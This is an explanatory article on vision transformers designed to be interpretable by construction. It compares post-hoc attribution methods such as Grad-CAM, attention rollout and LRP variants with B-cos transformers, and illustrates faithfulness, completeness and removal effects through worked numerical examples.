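# Vision transformers designed to be explainable by construction

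## Vision transformers, heatmaps and faithfulness

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and repeatedly mixing information between them. People who rely on such a network, for instance in medicine or driving, often want to know which parts of the image led to its answer. The usual approach is to train the network and then run a separate method to estimate this. Some researchers instead change the network itself, so that the regions it highlights as evidence follow from how it computes its answer. To judge such designs, readers need to know how an ordinary vision transformer works and what people mean by a "faithful" heatmap.

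### From image to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, already the dominant architecture for text, to images with as few changes as possible. For example, the model cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, which is the patch's token.

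A token made this way doesn't encode where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding to it, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. The model also puts a class token in front of the patch tokens. This token doesn't represent any patch and starts out as the same learned vector for every image. With the class token included, the bird image is now a sequence of 197 tokens.

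The sequence then passes through a stack of identical-looking blocks (12 in the "Base" size of the model, 32 in the "Huge" size), each with its own learned weights. If z stands for the tokens entering a block, the block computes

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales each token. Only attention moves content between tokens. The model computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and a final matrix combines their results. The MLP (multilayer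 perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately.

The "z +" and "z′ +" in the two lines are skip connections, which add each step's result to the token's existing value. After the last block, a final linear layer converts the class token into one logit, or raw score, for each class, such as "cliff swallow" or "leopard". A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Some designs, such as the one in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023), average the patch tokens instead of using a class token.

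### What attention does to the beak's token

Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a beak, a wing and some water. Each token is three numbers recording how much beak, wing and water content it holds, so the beak's token starts as (1, 0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, this example sets the values equal to the tokens and leaves out normalisation and the MLP.

Say the beak's query scores 1.79 against its own key, 1.10 against the wing's and 0 against the water's. Exponentiating gives about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is therefore (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the skip connection adds the original (1, 0, 0). With some plausible weights for the other two tokens, one step looks like this:

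| Token | Content before | Weights on beak, wing, water | Content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (1.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Wing | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | (0.2, 1.7, 0.1) |
| Water | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | (0.1, 0.3, 1.6) |

A fifth of the beak token's content now comes from other tokens. A second step with the same weights changes the beak token to (2.63, 1.02, 0.35), and the share from other tokens rises to about a third. The token keeps the beak's position in the sequence, so anyone who maps it back onto the image will still place it on the beak.

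Real vision transformers have this freedom from the start because self-attention connects all patches at once, whereas convolutional networks, the older standard for images, have locality built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head mixes tokens. Even in the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches, and the distance grew with depth. Böhle and colleagues note that by the later layers, it is unclear whether a token still represents its original position.

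Most methods that explain a decision through parts of an object assume that the vector at a part encodes mainly that part. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, call this the locality assumption and report that modern pretrained vision transformers violate it. Their example is a model that has learned from bird photographs that certain beak colours go with certain leg colours. Its features at the beak may then encode the legs as well. The result is called leakage, meaning that evidence credited to one region comes from others.

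### Post-hoc and built-in maps

A heatmap gives each pixel, patch or part a share of the credit for a logit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe heatmaps for language models as claims that some parts of the input mattered more than others to the decision, and this description also applies to vision models. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. A map that highlights the bird in an image will convince most viewers because they can see the bird, but they may learn little about the network from it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and they give the example of a judge who trusts the stated grounds for a prediction of reoffending.

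A post-hoc map comes from a separate method applied to a model that was not built to produce one. Common examples are Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers. All such methods depend on a prior choice, such as what counts as an "absent" pixel. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, which partly explains why different methods often disagree about the same prediction.

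A built-in map needs no separate explanation method, because its entries are the terms from which the model computes its logit. In the simplest case, a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the first input contributes exactly w₁x₁. The designs discussed below try to partly preserve this property in networks powerful enough to recognise birds.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" makes a claim that needs testing by the same standards as any post-hoc method. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

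### Three meanings of "faithful"

Jacovi and Goldberg also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. For image heatmaps, much of the argument depends on three properties that can each be stated exactly.

A map is *complete* if its values add up exactly to the logit. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) instead have the values add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and for a baseline, typically a black image. They use a baseline because blaming something usually involves imagining it absent. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) lists a second version for methods with no reference input, in which the values add up to the output itself. The contribution maps of Böhle and colleagues are complete in this second sense.

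Completeness restricts only the total of the credits. For a logit of 3, credits of +100 and −97 satisfy it, and so do credits of +2 and +1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a stronger axiom to address this weakness.

A map is *region-faithful* if the credit given to a region is computed from that region's pixels alone. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) introduced the term in *Keeping Parts Honest*. For example, repainting everything outside a bird's beak must not change the beak's credit. This is a much stricter requirement than highlighting the right place.

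The remaining property concerns the *removal effect* of a region R, which is the change in the logit when R is taken out of the image:

removal effect of R = logit(image) − logit(image without R)

A map that *predicts removal effects* gives high scores to the regions whose removal would lower the logit most. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness in roughly this way, but uses the probability of the predicted class instead of its logit. Under this definition, pixels with higher scores should influence the prediction more, and larger differences in score should correspond to larger differences in influence.

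It is hard to choose what should replace the removed part of an image. Wu and colleagues use the image's mean value, and Tomczyk and colleagues try mean colour, blur and noise. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that such tests use unnatural images, so the score might drop simply because the network never saw anything like them in training.

A heatmap can have some of these properties without the others, as the three-patch image shows. Suppose the logit for "tern" is the sum of a score from each token, and the score is the token's beak content plus twice its wing content, with water content ignored. After one attention step the scores are 2.2 for the beak's token, 3.6 for the wing's and 0.7 for the water's, and the logit is 6.5. These scores form a complete, built-in heatmap, yet the water patch receives 0.7 for content that came entirely from the bird. If we blank out one patch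 at a time and hold the attention weights fixed (in a real network they would shift too), the logit falls by 1.9 for the beak, 4.6 for the wing and 0 for the water, so the map ranks the patches correctly but gives the wrong amounts.

Region-faithfulness does not guarantee the other two properties either. A model might score the beak from the beak's pixels and the wing from the wing's, get 3 for each, and take the larger score as its logit. Both credits are region-faithful, but they add up to 6 while the logit is 3, and removing either part alone does not change the logit, provided a blank patch scores below 3. Conversely, a map made by blanking each region and recording the change predicts removal effects perfectly, by construction, but every number in it may depend on the whole image. How far the three properties diverge in trained networks has to be measured.

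### ImageNet-1k and CUB-200

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. One is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 general classes. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" as examples. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual recognition contest that the dataset comes from, which began in 2010. Image classifiers are commonly compared by their accuracy on ImageNet-1k, so a design that sacrifices accuracy for explainability will usually score lower on it.

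CUB-200 (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains photographs of 200 bird species. Similar species may differ mainly in the colour of the bill or legs, so telling them apart can require close inspection of parts. This makes the dataset a natural test for methods that explain a decision part by part. It also includes keypoints marking where the parts are, so researchers can check whether a part the model has found on its own, such as the beak, is correctly located.

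Researchers propose four ways to get a trustworthy heatmap from a vision transformer. The first leaves the transformer unchanged and explains it after training. The second turns the whole network into a single weighted sum over pixels, as B-cos networks do. The third has the network decide by comparing parts of the image with learned example parts, called prototypes. The fourth computes each piece of evidence only from its own pixels. Advocates of these approaches disagree about whether the highlighted region really supplied the evidence, how much the design reduces accuracy, whether built-in maps do better than Grad-CAM on faithfulness tests, and whether the maps help the people who look at them.

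## Explaining an ordinary transformer after training

The easiest option is to run a separate explanation method on the transformer after training. This leaves the network unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. The method also works on models already in use, and a better one can replace it later without retraining the network.

This is still possible when tokens mix, because a post-hoc method can trace the mixing backwards. In the three-patch image, tracing content back to its original patch gives 1.9 for the beak, 4.6 for the wing and 0 for the water. This map is complete, and it matches the effects of removing each patch with attention held fixed. A real transformer is harder to trace because its attention weights depend on the image and its other layers are nonlinear. Post-hoc methods differ mainly in how they handle these two difficulties.

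### Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Input×Gradient

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. If A_k is the k-th feature map and y is the logit of the class we want to explain, the method computes

α_k = average over grid positions of ∂y/∂A_k

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

A feature map therefore gets a large weight if raising its values would raise the logit.

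A vision transformer has no such layer. The patch tokens after the last block can't substitute for it, because the classifier reads only the class token, so the gradient for every patch token there is zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, got the best results from the attention weights of the last layer. For each head, they arranged the class token's weights on the patch tokens as a grid, which gives 12 feature maps of 14 × 14 in ViT-Base. The resulting Grad-CAM map differs between classes, but it covers only the last step, in which the class token collects content from the patches. If the water's token already holds wing content by then, the map will attribute that content to the water.

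Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, covers all the layers. For a network with B blocks, where A_b holds the attention weights of block b and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection,

Â_b = I + average over heads of A_b

rollout = Â_B · … · Â_2 · Â_1

The heatmap is the class token's row of this product. In the three-patch image, two steps of rollout give the beak's token the row (2.63, 1.02, 0.35), which is exactly its content after two steps. They match because that example set the values equal to the tokens and left out the MLP. Real networks transform the tokens into values and include an MLP, and rollout leaves out both.

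Rollout's formula also doesn't include the class logit, so it produces the same map for "leopard" as for "vase" and gives positive credit even to a patch that counts against a class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

Input×Gradient gives each input value x_i the credit x_i · ∂y/∂x_i. For example, if a network's only output is y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), the input (3, 1) gives an output of 5 and a gradient of (2, −1). The credits are 6 and −1, which add up to the output. The credits always add up to the output in networks made only of linear layers and ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero), provided there are no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). If the example network had a bias of 1, so that y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the output would be 6 but the credits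 would still add up to 5.

Böhle and colleagues describe piecewise-linear networks like this as dynamic linear, meaning that the output equals the input multiplied by a matrix that depends on the input. Input×Gradient gives the exact terms of that product. Yet they find the maps very noisy and hard for people to interpret, so a map can be complete and still be of little use. Their remedy is to train the network so that its weights align with the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the noise to "gradient shattering", in which a deep network's gradients vary erratically between similar inputs.

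Input×Gradient isn't complete in a transformer, because attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the image. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the output is 3, but the formula gives each factor a credit of 3, for a total of 6. Chefer and colleagues prove that matrix multiplication in general doubles the total credit in this way when credit passes back by the corresponding rule.

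### Repairing the backward pass

Several of the newer methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015. LRP starts with the logit and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. The basic version divides each neuron's share of the logit among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Chefer and colleagues found that dividing credit proportionally fails in two places in a transformer: in attention, where the total credit doubles, and at skip connections, where large numbers can cancel. If a layer adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, dividing one unit of credit proportionally assigns them credits of 1,000 and −999. The total is right, but the individual credits are useless. Their method rescales the credits after both operations so that the total is preserved and neither branch can receive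 more than the whole.

It then combines the layers as rollout does, but with different matrices:

Ā_b = I + average over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

Here ∇A_b is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the attention weights, R_b is the credit those weights received, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. In effect, the formula replaces each attention weight with an estimate of how much it contributed to the class logit.

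Chefer and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet validation set by masking pixels, starting with those that a method credited most, and measuring the area under the network's accuracy curve. A lower score is better because it means the masked pixels mattered. Their method scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout, 34.1 for Grad-CAM and 41.9 for unmodified LRP. Rollout did much better than Grad-CAM even though it can't tell classes apart. One likely reason is that ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a map that simply finds the object will do well. Chefer and colleagues' method still scored 18.0 when it used only the last block, so most of the gain came from weighting attention by gradient and credit rather than from multiplying through the layers.

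Although propagation conserves the credits, the final map is not complete, because the formula then multiplies them by gradients and discards the negative products. Achtibat and colleagues object that the result approximates a mean *squared* relevance, which is no longer an additive share of the logit, and that it can't show evidence against a class.

Their own method, AttnLRP, keeps LRP's bookkeeping all the way back to the input. It approximates each operation by a linear function at the actual input. If output j of a layer has value f_j and credit R_j, input i receives from it

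(∂f_j/∂x_i) · x_i · R_j / f_j

For the softmax, whose outputs are the attention weights s_j, adding this up over all outputs gives input i the credit

x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

The subtracted part accounts for the fact that raising one attention score lowers all the other weights. Where attention multiplies weights by values, AttnLRP gives half the credit to each (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). An earlier variant, CP-LRP, sends no credit through the attention weights, effectively holding them fixed, as in the three-patch image.

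Both rules satisfy completeness, so it can't be used to choose between them. When 0.5 multiplies 6, AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to each factor, while CP-LRP assigns 0 to the first and 3 to the second, and both add up to 3. Setting either factor to zero would remove all 3, so neither split matches the effect of removing each factor. The choice of rule is a convention that the explainer adds to the network. Achtibat and colleagues also note that bias terms absorb part of the credit, so the total isn't strictly conserved unless the method counts the biases as extra inputs.

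A new kind of layer may also need a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching the rules to the elementary operations that automatic-differentiation software records when it runs a network.

*LibraGrad* (2024) corrects the gradient by removing or rescaling some paths in the backward pass, so that the gradient terms for inputs and biases add up properly again. The forward pass stays the same, and existing gradient methods can use the corrected gradient. On one perturbation score, for which a random ranking gets 49.9, the correction raised Input×Gradient from 60.4 to 76.9, but a Grad-CAM variant only from 62.9 to 66.5. However, these numbers are for MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes patches without attention, so they don't measure how well the correction works with attention.

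*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) modifies rollout. The method multiplies the attention matrices through the layers separately for each head, so that averaging doesn't blur the heads together. In each head's result, it sets entries at least K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. The heatmap is the sum of these filtered maps, each weighted by its head's largest value. A second version first multiplies attention by its gradient, which makes the map class-specific.

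On 5,000 ImageNet images, AttnLRP came first in their perturbation test and the class-specific filter second. The order was reversed on two smaller datasets, one of Mexican buildings and one of scenes with several objects. The filter takes about 0.03 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP and 0.18 for Chefer and colleagues' method. But maps made by thresholding aren't guaranteed to satisfy completeness, and part of their case for the filter is that its maps agree with where people look, which is evidence of plausibility. Visual impressions don't settle much either. Achtibat and colleagues criticize rollout maps for checkerboard patterns, and Ayyar and colleagues criticize AttnLRP's maps for the same thing.

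### Randomising the weights

A more basic objection is that some maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards. This destroys the predictions, so a map that explains them ought to change too. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which is known for its crisp pictures, changed very little when the upper layers were random and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Input×Gradient maps could also keep the outline of the object, because multiplying by the pixel values reproduces it.

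These experiments predate vision transformers, but we can predict part of the result for rollout from its formula. Randomising only the final linear layer makes every logit meaningless but leaves the rollout map exactly the same. The first version of Ayyar and colleagues' filter has the same problem. Such maps can still be read as showing where information flowed, but that doesn't explain why the network answered "leopard".

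In a 2023 reply, Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes several developers of LRP, showed that uninformative noise maps easily score well in the randomisation check. They also showed that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so channels with strong activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should therefore change only partly. They concluded that the check is a poor way to rank methods, which seems right. It is still a good way to reject a method whose map doesn't change at all.

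### Training an interpreter, or smoothing the image

Two proposals fall between explaining a finished model and designing an explainable one. The first is the interpretability-aware vision transformer, IA-ViT, from Qiang and colleagues. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes it as having a predictor and an interpreter. The predictor classifies the image from the class token as usual, while the interpreter receives only the patch tokens and makes its own prediction with a single attention head and an MLP. Training combines three losses, which reward correct predictions, agreement between the interpreter's output and the predictor's, and similarity between their attention. The interpreter's attention then serves as the heatmap. On CIFAR10 (small pictures of objects and animals) and CelebA (faces), it did better than post-hoc methods in deletion and insertion tests, which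 remove or restore pixels in order of their assigned importance.

Still, the interpreter only imitates the predictor, and two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. The similarity loss makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mondal and Jagtap describe a related result from language models, in which Jain and Wallace shifted attention to entirely different words with almost no change in the prediction. IA-ViT also lacks the main advantage of post-hoc methods, which is that they work on a network that has already been trained, because its interpreter has to be trained together with the network.

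The second proposal, from Hu and colleagues in 2024, aims to keep heatmaps stable when someone tampers slightly with the image. Their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to an ordinary vision transformer. They call the resulting system a "faithful" vision transformer if, for every image within a given distance of the original, the highest-scoring places in the heatmap largely overlap with the original's and the prediction stays close to the original prediction.

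Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce this work and confirmed the general trend. Under an attack that altered each pixel value by at most 8/255, heatmaps from Chefer and colleagues' method matched the outlines of objects with a pixel accuracy of 0.73, and smoothing raised this to 0.77. Smoothing did not help some other combinations of model and explanation method. With DeiT, another vision transformer, it lowered the accuracy of raw attention maps from 0.66 to 0.60. Many of the unsmoothed baselines also scored below the published figures, possibly because Kurek and colleagues had to use code that the original authors described as outdated.

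Kurek and colleagues couldn't verify either of the two theorems they examined as originally stated. They found a counterexample to one and judged the proof of the other insufficient, then proved revised versions of both. They also dispute the claim that the method is efficient, because smoothing made some explanations more than ten times slower.

Their most important objection here is to the name. The definition covers only stability, so they would call the result a "robust" vision transformer. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would meet the condition on heatmaps, whatever the network had used to reach its answer.

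## Making the whole network one weighted sum: B-cos transformers

Post-hoc methods need a rule for sending credit backwards through a network, and completeness doesn't determine which rule is right. Böhle and colleagues avoid much of this problem by changing the network itself. They want every image x to have a matrix W(x) for which

logits = W(x) · x

holds exactly. They also want training to shape this matrix so that people can recognise what its rows show.

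ReLU networks without bias terms already satisfy this equation, but their maps are too noisy to read, so most of a B-cos network's design is meant to make the matrix readable.

Each row of W(x) belongs to one class and holds one weight for every number in the image. B-cos networks describe each pixel with six numbers, so for a 224 × 224 image the row for "leopard" has 301,056 weights, and the full matrix for all 1,000 ImageNet classes has about 301 million. In practice, people look at one row at a time, displayed as a picture.

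### The B-cos unit

Most of the units in an ordinary network take the dot product of a weight vector w with an input x, which equals

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of x. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Such a unit can produce a large output just because its weights are large, even if they point in a very different direction from the input.

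Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, start from this formula and make two changes. They rescale the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and they raise the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B · sign(cos(x, ŵ))

Since ŵ · x equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), one factor of the cosine can go back into the dot product:

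output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

A B-cos unit with B = 1 is an ordinary unit with a weight vector of length 1. With B = 2, the usual setting, the unit also multiplies its dot product by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector.

For example, take x = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and B = 2. The weight (1, 0) gives a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The weight (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so the cosine is 1, the dot product is 5, and the output is 5 × 1 = 5.

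The output of a B-cos unit is at most ‖x‖, which is 5 here, because ŵ has length 1 and the cosine is never larger than 1. The unit reaches this maximum only if the weight is aligned with the input. An ordinary unit has no such limit, and would output 30 for the same x with the weight (10, 0). A larger B shrinks the output of misaligned weights further. With B = 3, the weight (1, 0) gives only 1.08, while the aligned weight still gives 5.

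We can read either output as a weighted sum of the inputs. For the aligned weight, the output of 5 is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the first input plus 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from the second. For the weight (1, 0), the effective weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), so the contributions are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.

This reading treats the cosine as a fixed number, although it too depends on x. Input×Gradient lets the cosine vary, and for the weight (1, 0) it gives credits of about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The exact equation therefore doesn't single out W(x), and holding the cosine fixed is still a convention. Unlike with a post-hoc rule, the designers train the network with this convention in mind, so that the weights it exposes are worth looking at. But a contribution doesn't predict how much the output would drop without that input, because removing an input also changes the cosine.

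### How the layers become one matrix

A layer of B-cos units multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the unit-length weights, each scaled by its own cosine factor. If W̃_j is this matrix for layer j and a_j is the layer's input, a network with L layers computes

logits = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃_2(a_2) · W̃_1(x) · x

For a given image all these matrices are known, so we can multiply them together, and the product is W(x).

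Suppose the first layer has two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and x is again (3, 4). The first unit outputs 5. The other is at right angles to x and outputs 0, so its row in the matrix shrinks to (0, 0). A class unit with the weight (0.8, 0.6) then receives (5, 0). Its dot product is 4 and its cosine is 0.8, which makes the logit 3.2. The effective weights of the class unit are 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), and multiplying them by the first layer's matrix gives the row

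0.64 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.48 × (0, 0) = (0.384, 0.512)

Multiplying this row by the input, entry by entry, gives contributions of 1.152 and 2.048, which add up to 3.2.

The heatmap for a class comes from multiplying each number in the image by its weight in the class's row of W(x), then adding the six products for each pixel. A backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants computes this row without building the whole matrix.

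The same multiplication can stop at any layer, so the method also explains units inside the network. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Böhle and colleagues found features in layer 87 that responded to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks or faces with headgear, despite changes in colour, size and pose. When two classes score similarly, subtracting one class's contribution map from the other's shows which pixels favour which class, and the result sums to the difference between the logits.

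### Why training makes the matrix readable

The weights of an ordinary linear model often don't resemble the thing they detect. Suppose one pixel records the brightness of an object plus the background, and a second pixel records the background alone. The weights (1, −1) isolate the object perfectly because the −1 cancels the background. The −1 doesn't mean that the second pixel contains evidence against the object.

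Böhle and colleagues show how B changes this in a small experiment with points in a plane. They kept the points of one class fixed and moved the distracting points of the other. With B = 1, the best weight vector for the first class changed direction because it depended on the boundary between the classes. With a large B, the best weight vector pointed at the first class both before and after the move.

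Each unit's output in a B-cos network is bounded, and a plain stack of B-cos layers reaches its largest possible output only if every unit is aligned with its input. Training that rewards a high "leopard" logit on photographs of leopards therefore also rewards weights that match what those photographs have in common. The weights should align with useful patterns for this reason, but a trained network may not come near the bound, and people may not recognise the patterns.

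The loss has to reward high logits for this to work. The softmax loss that most classifiers use depends only on differences between logits, so Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For each class the model computes

probability = sigmoid(logit / T + b)

where T and b are constants, and the probabilities of different classes needn't add up to 1. With C classes, they set b = log(1/(C − 1)), which turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 1/C. For ImageNet b is about −6.9. A class with no evidence at all then has a probability of 0.001, while a probability of 0.9 requires a scaled logit of about 9.1. The correct class therefore needs a lot of positive evidence, and the other classes need none. Since b comes in after the logit, it doesn't affect whether the map adds up to the logit.

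Removing the bias terms wasn't enough for some networks on ImageNet. Böhle and colleagues found models, such as a ResNet-18, whose maps highlighted the edges of every picture. Because every photograph has edges, the network could use them to give all 1,000 classes a large positive logit. It then used the object's features to lower the logits of the wrong classes. In effect, the edges served as bias terms.

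The maps were accurate, because the positive terms did come from the edges. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again but would not have changed the model, so the researchers changed the training target instead. Under the usual target of 0 for a wrong class, the loss keeps falling as the logit becomes more negative, which rewards negative evidence. With a target of 1/C, the loss is lowest when the logit is exactly 0. In models trained this way, the positive evidence came from the object.

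Alignment also has drawbacks. Poorly aligned units pass on so little signal that in deep networks with a high B, the outputs faded to zero. Böhle and colleagues had to multiply each layer's output by a constant to keep the networks training. On CIFAR-10, raising B made the maps better at locating the right object but eventually reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Six numbers for each colour

Images normally store a pixel as its red, green and blue values, (r, g, b). B-cos networks use six values, (r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b). One reason is that a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) in the usual encoding, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight. A network trained to produce large outputs would therefore be biased towards bright regions. In the longer encoding, every pixel's values add up to 3, and a dark region can contribute as much as a bright one.

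The other reason for adding three values is that it lets people view the weights in colour. Alignment affects a weight vector's direction but not its length, so the direction alone has to determine the colour. In the usual three-value encoding, the nearly black (0.001, 0, 0) and the bright red (1, 0, 0) point the same way, so direction can't distinguish them. The extra values give every colour its own direction.

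To draw the picture, Böhle and colleagues keep only the pixels with a positive total contribution, turn the direction of each pixel's weights back into a colour, and make pixels with longer weight vectors more opaque. The results often look like cut-outs of the object, although no step copies or masks the photograph. Only the full contribution map can add up to the logit, because it also includes the pixels that count against the class.

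### Attention, normalisation and MLPs

A vision transformer as a whole has a W(x) only if every kind of layer in it multiplies its input by some matrix. Böhle and colleagues add that each layer's output should be bounded, reach that bound only when the weights and input align, and affect the size of the final logits.

**Attention** needs the least modification. For a given image, the attention weights are fixed numbers, so averaging the values with them is already a dynamic linear step, and the weights enter W(x) directly.

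Like CP-LRP, W(x) treats the attention weights as fixed. The map therefore shows what content attention moved, but not which parts of the input determined the attention weights. A patch that affects the output only by redirecting attention to other patches receives no attribution.

Still, W(x) goes back to the pixels rather than stopping at the tokens, so in the "tern" example it would give the water patch 0, not 0.7. Böhle and colleagues describe their method as supplying what attention rollout leaves out.

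**Layer normalisation** subtracts a token's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. For example, the token (2, 4, 6) becomes (−2, 0, 2) and then, after division by 1.63, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Subtracting the mean is linear. The division isn't, but the factor 1/1.63 can be treated like the cosines and attention weights, as a number that depends on the image. Only the learned shift must be removed, because it adds a term that doesn't come from the input.

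Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos ResNet-20 networks with bias terms on CIFAR-10 and measured how much of the gap between the two highest logits came from the biases. With two common types of normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap, so a map of pixel contributions would have missed most of the reason for the decision. With layer normalisation, the type used in transformers, the biases didn't seem decisive, but B-cos networks still leave them out of every layer.

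**MLPs** consist of two linear layers with a GELU activation function between them. The B-cos version replaces both linear layers with B-cos layers. It can drop the GELU because a B-cos unit with B above 1 is already nonlinear. Some versions compute each unit twice with different weights and keep the larger result (MaxOut). For any one image, this selects one of two weight rows for each unit, so the layer still multiplies its input by a matrix.

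Normalisation weakens the argument from bounded outputs. If a layer rescales its input, there is no longer any benefit to a unit producing a larger output. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that a B-cos layer followed by batch normalisation gives the same result whether or not its weights have length 1. For such networks, the case for readable maps depends more on the cosine factor and on experiments.

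### Two designs and the missing part of the map

Böhle and colleagues have published two quite different B-cos transformers, the earlier one in a January 2023 preprint and the later one in the journal paper.

| Part | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transformer | 13, 38 or 87 layers of a frozen B-cos DenseNet-121 | A B-cos patch projection, or four convolutional layers |
| B-cos layers in attention | Values and output projection | Output projection only |
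| Layer normalisation | Only for queries and keys | Kept, without the learned shift |
| Position | A learned prior that multiplies the attention weights | Position embeddings added to the tokens |
| Map over the image | Complete | Incomplete |

The preprint's transformers take as input the features of a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet, rather than patches of raw pixels. That network's weights stay fixed during training to save computation, and training everything gave comparable results for individual architectures. W(x) covers the convolutional layers too, so the explanation is still of the whole model. But the 87 convolutional layers may already do much of the recognition, so these models are weaker evidence that transformers in particular can become readable.

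The designs also differ in where they apply layer normalisation. The preprint's design applies it only when computing the attention weights, so the size of each layer's output still affects the logits. Normalisation is needed there because large inputs would otherwise push the softmax to extremes, where its gradients almost vanish.

Papers differ on which parts of attention to convert. The journal paper compares several options and reports the best results when queries, keys and values remain ordinary linear layers, perhaps because these work better with the softmax. *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (2024) instead proposes replacing all the linear transforms of the original vision transformer with B-cos transforms.

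The most important difference is how the model knows where each patch was. Böhle and colleagues argue in the preprint that the usual position embeddings suit B-cos units badly. A unit has to match its whole input to produce a large output, so it would have to learn a beak at the top left and a beak in the centre as different patterns. They therefore keep position out of the tokens and put it into attention. Every head in every layer learns a table with one entry for each pair of positions, and the model computes

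attention weights = softmax(content scores) × softmax(position table)

where × multiplies matching entries.

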